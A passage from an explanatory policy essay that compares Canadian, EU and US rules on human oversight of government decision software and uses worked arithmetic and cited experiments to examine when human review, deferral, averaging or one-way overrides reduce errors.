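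Systems from before April 2020 are exempt from the directive until a department significantly modifies them, for example by applying them to a new group of clients. The Canadian food agency may therefore have brought its risk model under the directive by adding manufactured foods to it in 2023. That depends on whether choosing which plant to inspect is an "administrative decision", meaning one that can affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Whether it is one is unclear from the guide.

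A department's duties depend on the system's impact level, which comes from a questionnaire that the department fills in and publishes.

| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Share of the maximum risk score | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | 0–25% | Software may decide |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | 26–50% | Software may decide |
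| III | High, lasting, hard to reverse | 51–75% | A person must decide |
| IV | Very high, permanent | 76–100% | A person must decide |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires a person to intervene at specific points in the process in Level III and IV cases. A department's most senior official must approve a Level III system before it starts, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the final human decision as a requirement. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the latest amendments, kept that requirement and proposed that people also review the system's recommendations for accuracy. The draft would have made departments record overrides and use the records to find faults. Such a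 rule might have exposed Allegheny County's faulty scores sooner.

The scoring deserves attention because it can remove the human decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points gets 15 percent off its risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it in Level III. With 62 safeguard points the department qualifies for the discount, and the score falls to

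90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45 percent.

The system is now in Level II, which allows software to make the final decision. With 61 safeguard points, it would have stayed in Level III. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but many of these questions concern consultation, data quality and privacy. Good answers to them do not make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On risk questions, this means an unknown risk is scored as low. Publication and expert review, which the directive requires from Level II upward, may catch an implausibly low score.

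The 2023 text's fallback clause required departments running higher-impact systems to have "system recovery strategies, business continuity plans, and other relevant security controls" in case the system became unavailable. Level I systems were exempt. The consultation draft left the clause out, but the final text seems to have kept it, because the section numbers cited in current official guidance leave room for it and the draft's numbering did not. The wording is loose enough that a department could comply with a plan to restore the software from a backup, without training any caseworkers to decide claims by hand.

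### The European Union: when a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies whether or not the software uses AI. It would cover debts raised the way they were under Robodebt.

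The article allows an organisation to automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can always demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Public bodies usually rely on the third case, where the article leaves the safeguards to the authorising law. The regulation's preamble says these should include human intervention, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is. A person refused a benefit by software may therefore have a weaker guaranteed right to human intervention than a customer refused a loan.

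Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a signature counted as enough human involvement, an agency could avoid the article by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the facts before the court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case.

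The court was worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the company that could explain it would have had no duty to do so. German law had previously left that gap open. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024), an industry-backed think tank, notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had once treated scoring as merely preparing data for a person's decision.

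Under the ruling, a system's legal status depends on what its users do. Article 22 would probably not cover Colorado's child protection teams if they worked in Europe, because their decisions barely tracked the scores. It could well cover an office that accepts 98 recommendations in 100, even if the office's procedures call for human judgement. An agency that wants to show that its staff make the decisions needs records of how often they disagree with the system and why, but the same test also gives managers a reason to want a few overrides for the sake of appearances.

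Regulators have tried to define what makes human review meaningful. The Dutch data protection authority, which had investigated the childcare benefits model, issued guidance in July 2025. It expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which monitors the EU's own institutions, advises more formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk uses than for low-risk ones.

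### The AI Act: duties that begin in December 2027

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing asylum claims and helping judges apply the law. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products, starting in 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they were already using comply. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide rule protecting people from badly supervised benefits algorithms.

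Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
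- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The public body that uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border work.

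Laws rarely name a cognitive bias, and the clause may push suppliers to build screens that make it easy to disagree with the system. But making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since the bias affects even well-trained experts. Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly argues that both EU laws neglect the quality of oversight and the overseers' place in an organisation's governance.

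Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. A supplier may achieve this resilience through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". These measures are optional and concern the technology. The British flight-planning system also had technical redundancy, in the form of an identical backup.

Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has to describe the oversight arrangements and what the body will do if the risks materialise. The assessment would be a natural place to plan for manual work, though the article does not mention such planning.

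### The United States: minimum practices with exceptions

In the United States, memo M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), tells federal agencies to adopt AI faster and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Having an official review the output does not by itself remove a system from this category.

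The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including benefit eligibility, fraud detection, immigration risk assessments, and the safety-critical functions of food safety mechanisms and traffic control systems. The FAA's SMART system seems to belong on this list if its advice is a principal basis for safety-critical decisions. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

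The memo covers less than its list suggests. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover Robodebt or the Canadian food agency's formula. It does not bind states, counties or state courts, which run the American child protection and bail tools described earlier. It also gives the public no enforceable rights.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that sets out the expected benefit compared with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system has to review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let users and the public comment. The provisions on oversight are more elastic:

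| Requirement | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Human oversight, intervention and accountability | Must be "suitable" for the use |
| A fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm | When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Timely human review and a chance to appeal | When appropriate |

Some flexibility is sensible. The memo's example is an automatic safety mechanism that has to act too quickly to wait for a person's approval. But unlike Canada's rules for its two higher levels, the memo doesn't require a person to make the final decision on a benefit claim.

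An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Publication is a real constraint on waivers, but it is weakened because the memo also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency. The officer can also exempt small pilots from the minimum practices, even when they affect real people, which is the opposite of the Canadian rule.

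The memo replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in 2024. The earlier memo also required agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. Losing that rule affects fallback as well as individual choice, because an office that regularly handles a few opt-outs keeps some staff practised at deciding cases manually.

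Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. They must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses but, unlike Canadian departments, do not have to publish their impact assessments. At a conference in Washington that October, officials reported progress mainly on training and controls. The State Department now gives new foreign service officers a module on which AI tools to use and how not to use them. The National Nuclear Security Administration restricts staff to specific models and monitors them continuously. These precautions are useful, but they do not show how often a reviewer has caught a wrong decision, and the memo does not require agencies to publish that.

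### Who must be able to override, and who must be able to carry on

| Rule | Who must be able to override? | Who must be able to carry on without the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | An official, who makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | The department must have a continuity plan for higher-impact systems |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation, if the affected person asks; for decisions authorised by law, the safeguards depend on that law | Nobody |
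| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The people assigned to oversee the system | Nobody |
| US memo M-25-21 | Whoever provides "suitable" oversight; a human reviewer on appeal, when appropriate | Nobody |

The right-hand column slightly overstates the gap, because general rules on government IT fill part of it. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires central government bodies to plan for backups and disaster recovery, and American agencies have separate contingency rules for their information systems. These rules mainly deal with restoring computer systems, so they would have helped the engineers in the British control centre more than the staff at its seven terminals.

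A fail-safe is also different from manual fallback. The British software failed safely when it shut down, but staff still had to enter flight plans by hand.

The omission is stranger because two of the regimes can force an agency to switch its system off. The AI Act requires a public body to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. The American memo requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly. An agency that can no longer decide cases by hand will be reluctant to find that its system performs badly, because it would then have to stop serving the public. Requirements to suspend a system would be more credible if the agency also had to show how many cases it could handle without it.

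### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers are wrong to rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies from around the world and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require an official to make the final decision, as Canada does at its higher impact levels. The most demanding require the official's involvement to be meaningful, for instance through training and the authority to disagree, which is the idea behind Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

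Green argues that all of these rules assume reviewers can tell good advice from bad, which people often struggle to do. Reviewers may defer to the system when it is wrong and override it when it is right. The bail judges who mostly did worse than a risk score are an example of the second problem. Explanations and training have not reliably solved these problems.

The second part of the argument is political. If a system is too inaccurate or unfair to decide on its own, and reviewers cannot reliably correct it, adding a reviewer only makes it look acceptable. The agency can then adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the caseworker who approved the decision gets the blame, rather than the managers who bought the software and set the caseload.

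Green therefore proposes moving the main check to before a system is in use. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Canada asks departments why they are automating and publishes their answers, and the American memo requires agencies to compare the system with the existing process. Neither requires an agency to prove that its reviewers can catch the system's mistakes. An agency could test this fairly easily by putting known errors into a sample of files and counting how many the reviewers find.

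The proposal would probably have stopped Robodebt, because officials would have had to defend income averaging in public. It is harder to apply to a promising tool with no track record. Colorado's evidence that risk scores reduced harm to children came from using them on real families, so an agency that needed such evidence in advance could never have collected it. Approving a limited randomised trial first would solve this, provided that agencies do not use the label "pilot" to avoid the rules. The proposal also requires proof only when an agency wants to automate, although officials working alone can be inaccurate and biased too, and they do not have to justify the existing process.

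### The case for individual review

People can defend individual review without claiming that reviewers are good at catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other reasons to involve a person, who can give reasons for a decision, treat the affected person with respect, take responsibility, slow a process down, or keep it going when the machine fails. They agree with Green that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for. They recommend choosing the role first, then giving the person the time, information and authority it requires.

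Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be open to judgement, because someone who could one day stand in the defendant's place understands what the decision means. A machine cannot be in that position, however accurate it is. If they are right, better software does not weaken the case for a human decision. But the argument is strongest for criminal trials and gets weaker as the stakes fall, and few people would insist on a human decision for a parking permit.

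The most practical reply to Green is that people can supply new information on appeal, such as a payslip or proof that the nursery really is 80 kilometres away. Green's evidence is mainly about officials who look at a system's output together with roughly the same data the system used. Members of the Australian tribunal needed no special skill in supervising algorithms to recognise the flaw in Robodebt's averages, because they had a claimant in front of them and a legal question to answer.

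That is a good reason to keep appeals, but not to rely on them alone, as the Robodebt appeals also showed. Green is more persuasive about routine sign-off, in which an official confirms hundreds of outputs without hearing from anyone. Rules that count both as "human involvement" let an agency comply through routine sign-off, which takes less work.

### The staffing dispute of October 2026

All these rules depend on agencies having people to do the reviewing. At the October conference in Washington, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors, and said, "We just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

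Rojas wants to give AI agents minimal privileges and a minimal role, and have them report back after doing the work. He would let them run without a person only where the agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks, and has a buffer zone separating its internal systems from the outside. Staff would monitor the networks and tools continuously.

Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the other side, saying the security threat from AI is already real. He said people who use AI are "still responsible for the consequences," as they would be if they gave a gun to a child.

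Rojas and Phogat were discussing IT and network security, where Rojas's proposal makes good sense. An agent that can read a log but cannot delete a file can do only limited damage, and nobody could approve each of its thousands of small actions. The approach works poorly for decisions about people. A system whose only privilege is refusing claims can still leave a family without money, and a person monitoring for unusual network traffic will not notice that the refusal was wrong. Phogat's comparison is right about who is responsible, but it does not explain where the staff would come from.

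The American memo does not list a lack of staff as grounds for a waiver, but a chief AI officer could still argue that human review has become an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. That argument will sound more convincing if the agency has cut staff. Staff cuts also reduce its fallback capacity, because an agency without enough people to check the system's decisions is unlikely to have enough to make those decisions when the system stops.

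## Dividing decisions between system and people: what the cases show

Letting people override a system does not guarantee that their overrides will help. Allegheny County's screeners, Colorado's child protection teams and the mid-Atlantic bail judges could all overrule a score, with very different results.

| Case | What the decision was based on | Who could override | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
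| Robodebt, Australia | Averaged income, usually with no official looking | Nobody beforehand; recipients could object | Almost none for the department, a lot for recipients | Unlawful debts against about 433,000 people |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | The application, and the fact that a model had flagged it | The reviewing official | A manual check of the riskiest files | Discriminatory selection, made ruinous by strict repayment rules |
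| Child protection, Allegheny | Score, new allegation and family records | The screener, with a supervisor's approval at the highest scores | Staff assessed each report | Staff overrode 43% of mistaken "mandatory" labels |
| Child protection, Colorado | Score, new allegation and family records | A team of about five, by agreement | A group discussion of each report | 21% fewer injury visits, though the estimate is fragile |
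| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Score, written report and a very short video hearing | The judge | A few minutes | About 90% of judges did worse than the score |

The child protection workers and the judges had facts that the score lacked, but most of the judges gave weight to the wrong ones. Extra information therefore helps only if it predicts the outcome and the person weighs it sensibly. The successful arrangement in Colorado was also the most expensive per case, with about five people in the room.

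The five cases differ in task, law and measure of success, so they cannot show which of these features mattered most. Simple arithmetic and a growing number of experiments help to answer that question.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose a person reviews every output of a system. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, calls a change that fixes an error a "corrective override" and one that makes a correct answer wrong a "detrimental override".

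The errors that get past the reviewer make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all decisions, and the errors the reviewer introduces make up (1 − *e*)*w*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Without review, the error rate would be *e*, so review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. The table shows this for a system that errs on 8 percent of cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
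|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught (*c*) | 40% | 60% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly changed (*w*) | 5% | 1% |
| Errors missed, as a share of all decisions | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Errors added, as a share of all decisions | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| Error rate after review | 9.4% | 4.1% |

The office would make fewer mistakes with no reviewer than with Reviewer A, although Reviewer A catches two errors in five. A small *w* adds many mistakes because it applies to the 92 percent of outputs that were right.

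This damage grows as the system gets better. Rearranging the condition shows that *c*/*w* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e* for review to reduce errors. When the system errs on 8 percent of cases, a reviewer has to be 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. At 2 percent the ratio has to be 49, and at 1 percent it has to be 99. Reviewer B's ratio is 60, so B adds more errors than they remove once the system's error rate falls below about 1.6 percent. If the supplier reduces the rate to 1 percent, B's changes raise it to 1.4 percent, even though B is no worse at the job than before.

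In practice, reviewers would probably change their habits as the system improved. Automation bias would lower *c*, because they would check less, and perhaps *w* too, because they would interfere less. Review would then do little good or harm, but the office would still pay for it.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but often they are not. When a system errs in 1 percent of cases, reviewer B is still worth having if the errors B catches are at least 1.65 times as bad as the errors B adds. The formula also assumes a yes-or-no decision. With more than two possible outcomes, a reviewer can spot a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one.

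Researchers have measured these quantities in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. If 30 percent of suggestions are wrong, the formula gives an error rate of 28.7 percent for the very experienced group, barely better than the suggestions alone, and 38.3 percent for the inexperienced group, which is worse. The suggestions were simulated and the researchers chose the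 error rate, so the numbers do not carry over to a real clinic, let alone a benefits office. They do show that even very experienced people can fail to correct more than half of the planted errors.

People may challenge a machine more readily than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed a first opinion from either AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. Even so, in ordinary screening, an estimated 20.8 percent of women would be called back when the AI went first, compared with 16.8 percent when a radiologist did. This is probably because the AI raised more false alarms, giving reviewers more to overturn.

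Reviewers may also override a system to follow their own preferences. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to pick one applicant from each pair for a job or a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. One group received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, a second received advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and a third had no AI.

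The participants knew which kind of AI they had, but followed the discriminatory one as readily as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, yet participants on average earned no more with an AI than without one, partly because they overrode it to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. In the formula's terms, *c* was low where a high value matters most legally, and *w* was large. In later interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. That seems reasonable, since Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system but does not specify when they should.

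### Passing only the doubtful cases to people

Deferral avoids much of the damage from *w* because people don't decide the cases the system handles well. Suppose an office has 10,000 cases. The system reports high confidence on 8,000 of them and gets 2 percent of those wrong. It reports low confidence on the other 2,000 and gets 25 percent wrong, whereas people get 12 percent wrong.

| | System decides everything | System defers the 2,000 doubtful cases |
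|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 8,000 confident cases | 160 | 160 |
| Errors in the 2,000 doubtful cases | 500 | 240 |
| Total errors | 660 | 400 |

Reviewer B would do slightly better by checking all 10,000 outputs, leaving about 357 errors, but would have to read five times as many files. Reviewer A would leave about 863 errors.

The reduction in errors depends on the system's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If the system made the same 660 errors but spread them evenly, it would be wrong on 6.6 percent of both groups and would make 528 errors in the cases it keeps. If people still erred on 12 percent of the 2,000 cases they receive, they would add 240 errors, for a total of 768, which is worse than leaving everything to the system. The office would be paying staff to decide cases that the system handles more accurately than they do, while most of the system's errors went uncorrected.

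Something similar happened in an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5-mini, a small and now dated language model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered questions on factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. A routing rule then chose the model's answer or the people's, depending on how confident each was. The model alone was right on 68.9 percent of the questions, and the combination on 69.3 percent.

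The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, so a perfect rule for deferring to people could have raised accuracy by 8.9 points. The actual rule raised it by 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7 percent and unaided people scored 28.4 percent, so cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for people. Specialists would presumably have done better than these online volunteers, but an office should measure its own staff's error rate on deferred cases before assuming that it is lower than the software's.

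Newer models can still be confidently wrong. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. The firm measures guessing with a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4 percent each on particular settings. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's models had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November was 59 percent, but Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in between, so the two Astra figures are not strictly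 comparable.

A model that knows more can still give wrong answers when it doesn't know the right ones. GPT-6.2 Astra came second for the share of questions answered correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79 percent correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it got about 12 percent wrong, which is more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

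Suppose an agency passes a case to staff whenever the model declines to give a full answer. Out of every 1,000 questions the model cannot get right, one that answers 4 percent wrongly instead of declining would send about 960 to staff, while one that answers 59 percent wrongly would send only about 410. Recalling facts is a different task from assessing a claim, and an agency can use a confidence measure other than whether the model declines to answer. But these figures are a good reason not to rely on a language model to identify the cases that need a person, at least until the agency has tested it on its own cases.

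That testing takes staff time. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats deferral as a statistical problem of automating as much as possible while keeping errors among the released answers below a limit. To set the threshold for deferral, experts have to judge a sample of the system's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The paper proves that every method needs a minimum amount of this checking. The sample has to include cases where the system is confident, because checking only the deferred ones would never reveal a confident error.

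### What experiments on combined decisions found

People often do better with AI advice than without it, but that is an easy test to pass. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve by always agreeing with it. Complementarity requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

On average, people and AI working together do not outperform the better of the two working alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result in standard deviations to compare studies that used different measures.

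| Comparison | Average difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern. In both, people had help from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion.

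This pattern fits the results for the bail judges. It also means that human review is hardest to justify on accuracy grounds where an agency has the best reason to buy the software. But the results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. Many participants were students or online workers, and the AI was much weaker than today's.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the fixed division of work that many public bodies use has hardly been tested. The average effect in those three experiments was positive (+0.22) but far from significant.

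Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found tentative evidence that people work better with AI when they learn which of their decisions were right. The typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback, and only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better (+0.30), although the margin of error includes zero.

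None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Feedback is a plausible explanation, though, because a person cannot learn which explanations to distrust without learning which outputs were wrong. In government, that feedback can be hard to get. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within weeks, but a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A benefits office can get feedback by thoroughly re-examining a random sample of claims and telling the original reviewers what it found.

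### Deciding before seeing the advice

Evidence is mixed on whether having staff reach their own decision before they see the system's output protects against automation bias. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see an AI's opinion of a medical case either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it before scored 85 percent and those who saw it after scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for clinicians without it. The order made no significant difference to the overall score (p = 0.22).

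Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a patient would notice. This AI scored well without a clinician (90 percent in the paper's abstract, 87 percent in its results), so being swayed by it was usually an advantage. If its advice had been worse, seeing it first might have hurt clinicians' performance, because that order made them easier to persuade.

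People who have committed to an answer are harder to persuade, even when they are wrong. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 occasions on which 27 participants had given an answer that differed from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42 percent with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were correct. Deciding first may therefore raise both *c* and *w*. Douglas County's child protection teams may be an example, as they opened the score after reaching a conclusion and then mostly explained the score away.

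In the clinicians' trial, those who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use as a check, so an agency that wants independent views should have the software record its output before an official types anything, and hide it until the official has recorded a decision.

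### Averaging two independent judgements

Once there are two independent judgements, nobody has to choose between them. The office can average them. Suppose an official and a system each score applicants with typical errors of *s* points, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. If neither is consistently too high or too low, the typical error of the average is

*s* × √((1 + *r*)/2).

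If *s* = 10 and the errors are unrelated, the average is off by about 7.1 points. At a correlation of 0.5 it is off by 8.7, and at 1 by the full 10, because the two always make the same error. Averaging has a similar effect on consistent bias. If officials mark one group 6 points too low and the system marks it 2 points too high, the average is 2 points too low. If both mark it 6 points too low, so does the average, and a system trained on officials' past decisions may well have the same bias as they do.

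Medicine has the most evidence that people and AI make different errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because their mistakes tended to cancel out. Berger and colleagues likewise say that the gains from statistically combining independent judgements are well documented, while people who see advice and then decide have a poor record.

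*How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compared public managers' and AI assessments of 2,000 real job candidates in government recruitment and found that combining them may reduce ethnic bias. In a separate experiment with 538 managers, those reminded that discrimination in hiring is unlawful prioritised AI advice over human advice. This is a reason to have managers record their assessments before they see the AI's, so that averaging the two doesn't count the AI's assessment twice.

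Averaging the judgements of an official and a system works well for tasks that produce a number, such as ranking candidates or choosing factories to inspect. It works less well for yes-or-no decisions, where a disagreement between one official and one system leaves a tie. Averaging also means that the official doesn't make the final decision, which may not satisfy a law that requires a person to make it.

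### Workload and one-way overrides

Reviewing every file leaves staff little time for each one. With 333 hours available, an office can give each of 10,000 files two minutes, or it can give ten minutes each to 2,000 files that the system defers to staff. Spreading attention across every file can also reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that when a task demands more attention than people can spare, they may accept an output without checking it, and that a language model's fluent, confident wording gives them little reason to question it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of online content moderation, argues that advising a person on every decision cannot work at high volume, and explores partial automation instead.

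An office can also reduce the review work by letting staff change outputs in only one direction. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 benefit claims, the system refuses 2,000, of which 200 should have succeeded, and approves 8,000, of which 160 should have failed. The reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of correct outputs.

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Total errors | Files read |
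|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 160 | 360 | 0 |
| Review of every decision | 472 | 154 | 626 | 10,000 |
| Review of refusals only | 80 | 250 | 330 | 2,000 |

Reviewing every decision more than doubles the number of people wrongly refused, because the reviewer turns 392 correct approvals into refusals. If staff may only reverse refusals, wrong refusals fall by 60 percent, but the office makes 90 more undeserved payments. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a political question, and the office would still need to audit some approvals to catch fraud. The one-way rule looks better with these invented figures because the system's refusals are less reliable than its approvals. An agency would have to check that its own system has the same weakness.

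The rule should require someone to look at each refusal. *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) describes a scale of automation that includes a level at which the machine acts unless a person vetoes it. This takes less staff time, but a reviewer who never opens the file approves the refusal by default.

Rules that let staff override a system in only one direction suit decisions where one kind of mistake mainly harms the state. They do not suit child protection, where investigating can harm a family and not investigating can harm a child. Allegheny County's supervisor rule is a milder version, since it makes it harder for staff to depart from the highest scores but does not forbid it.

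### What citizens want from the person involved

People want more than accuracy from a public decision. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people renew an identity card and apply for social housing at a simulated self-service kiosk. Depending on the group, AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a person decided with AI advice. The ratings did not differ significantly between groups, which is unsurprising with so few people in each.

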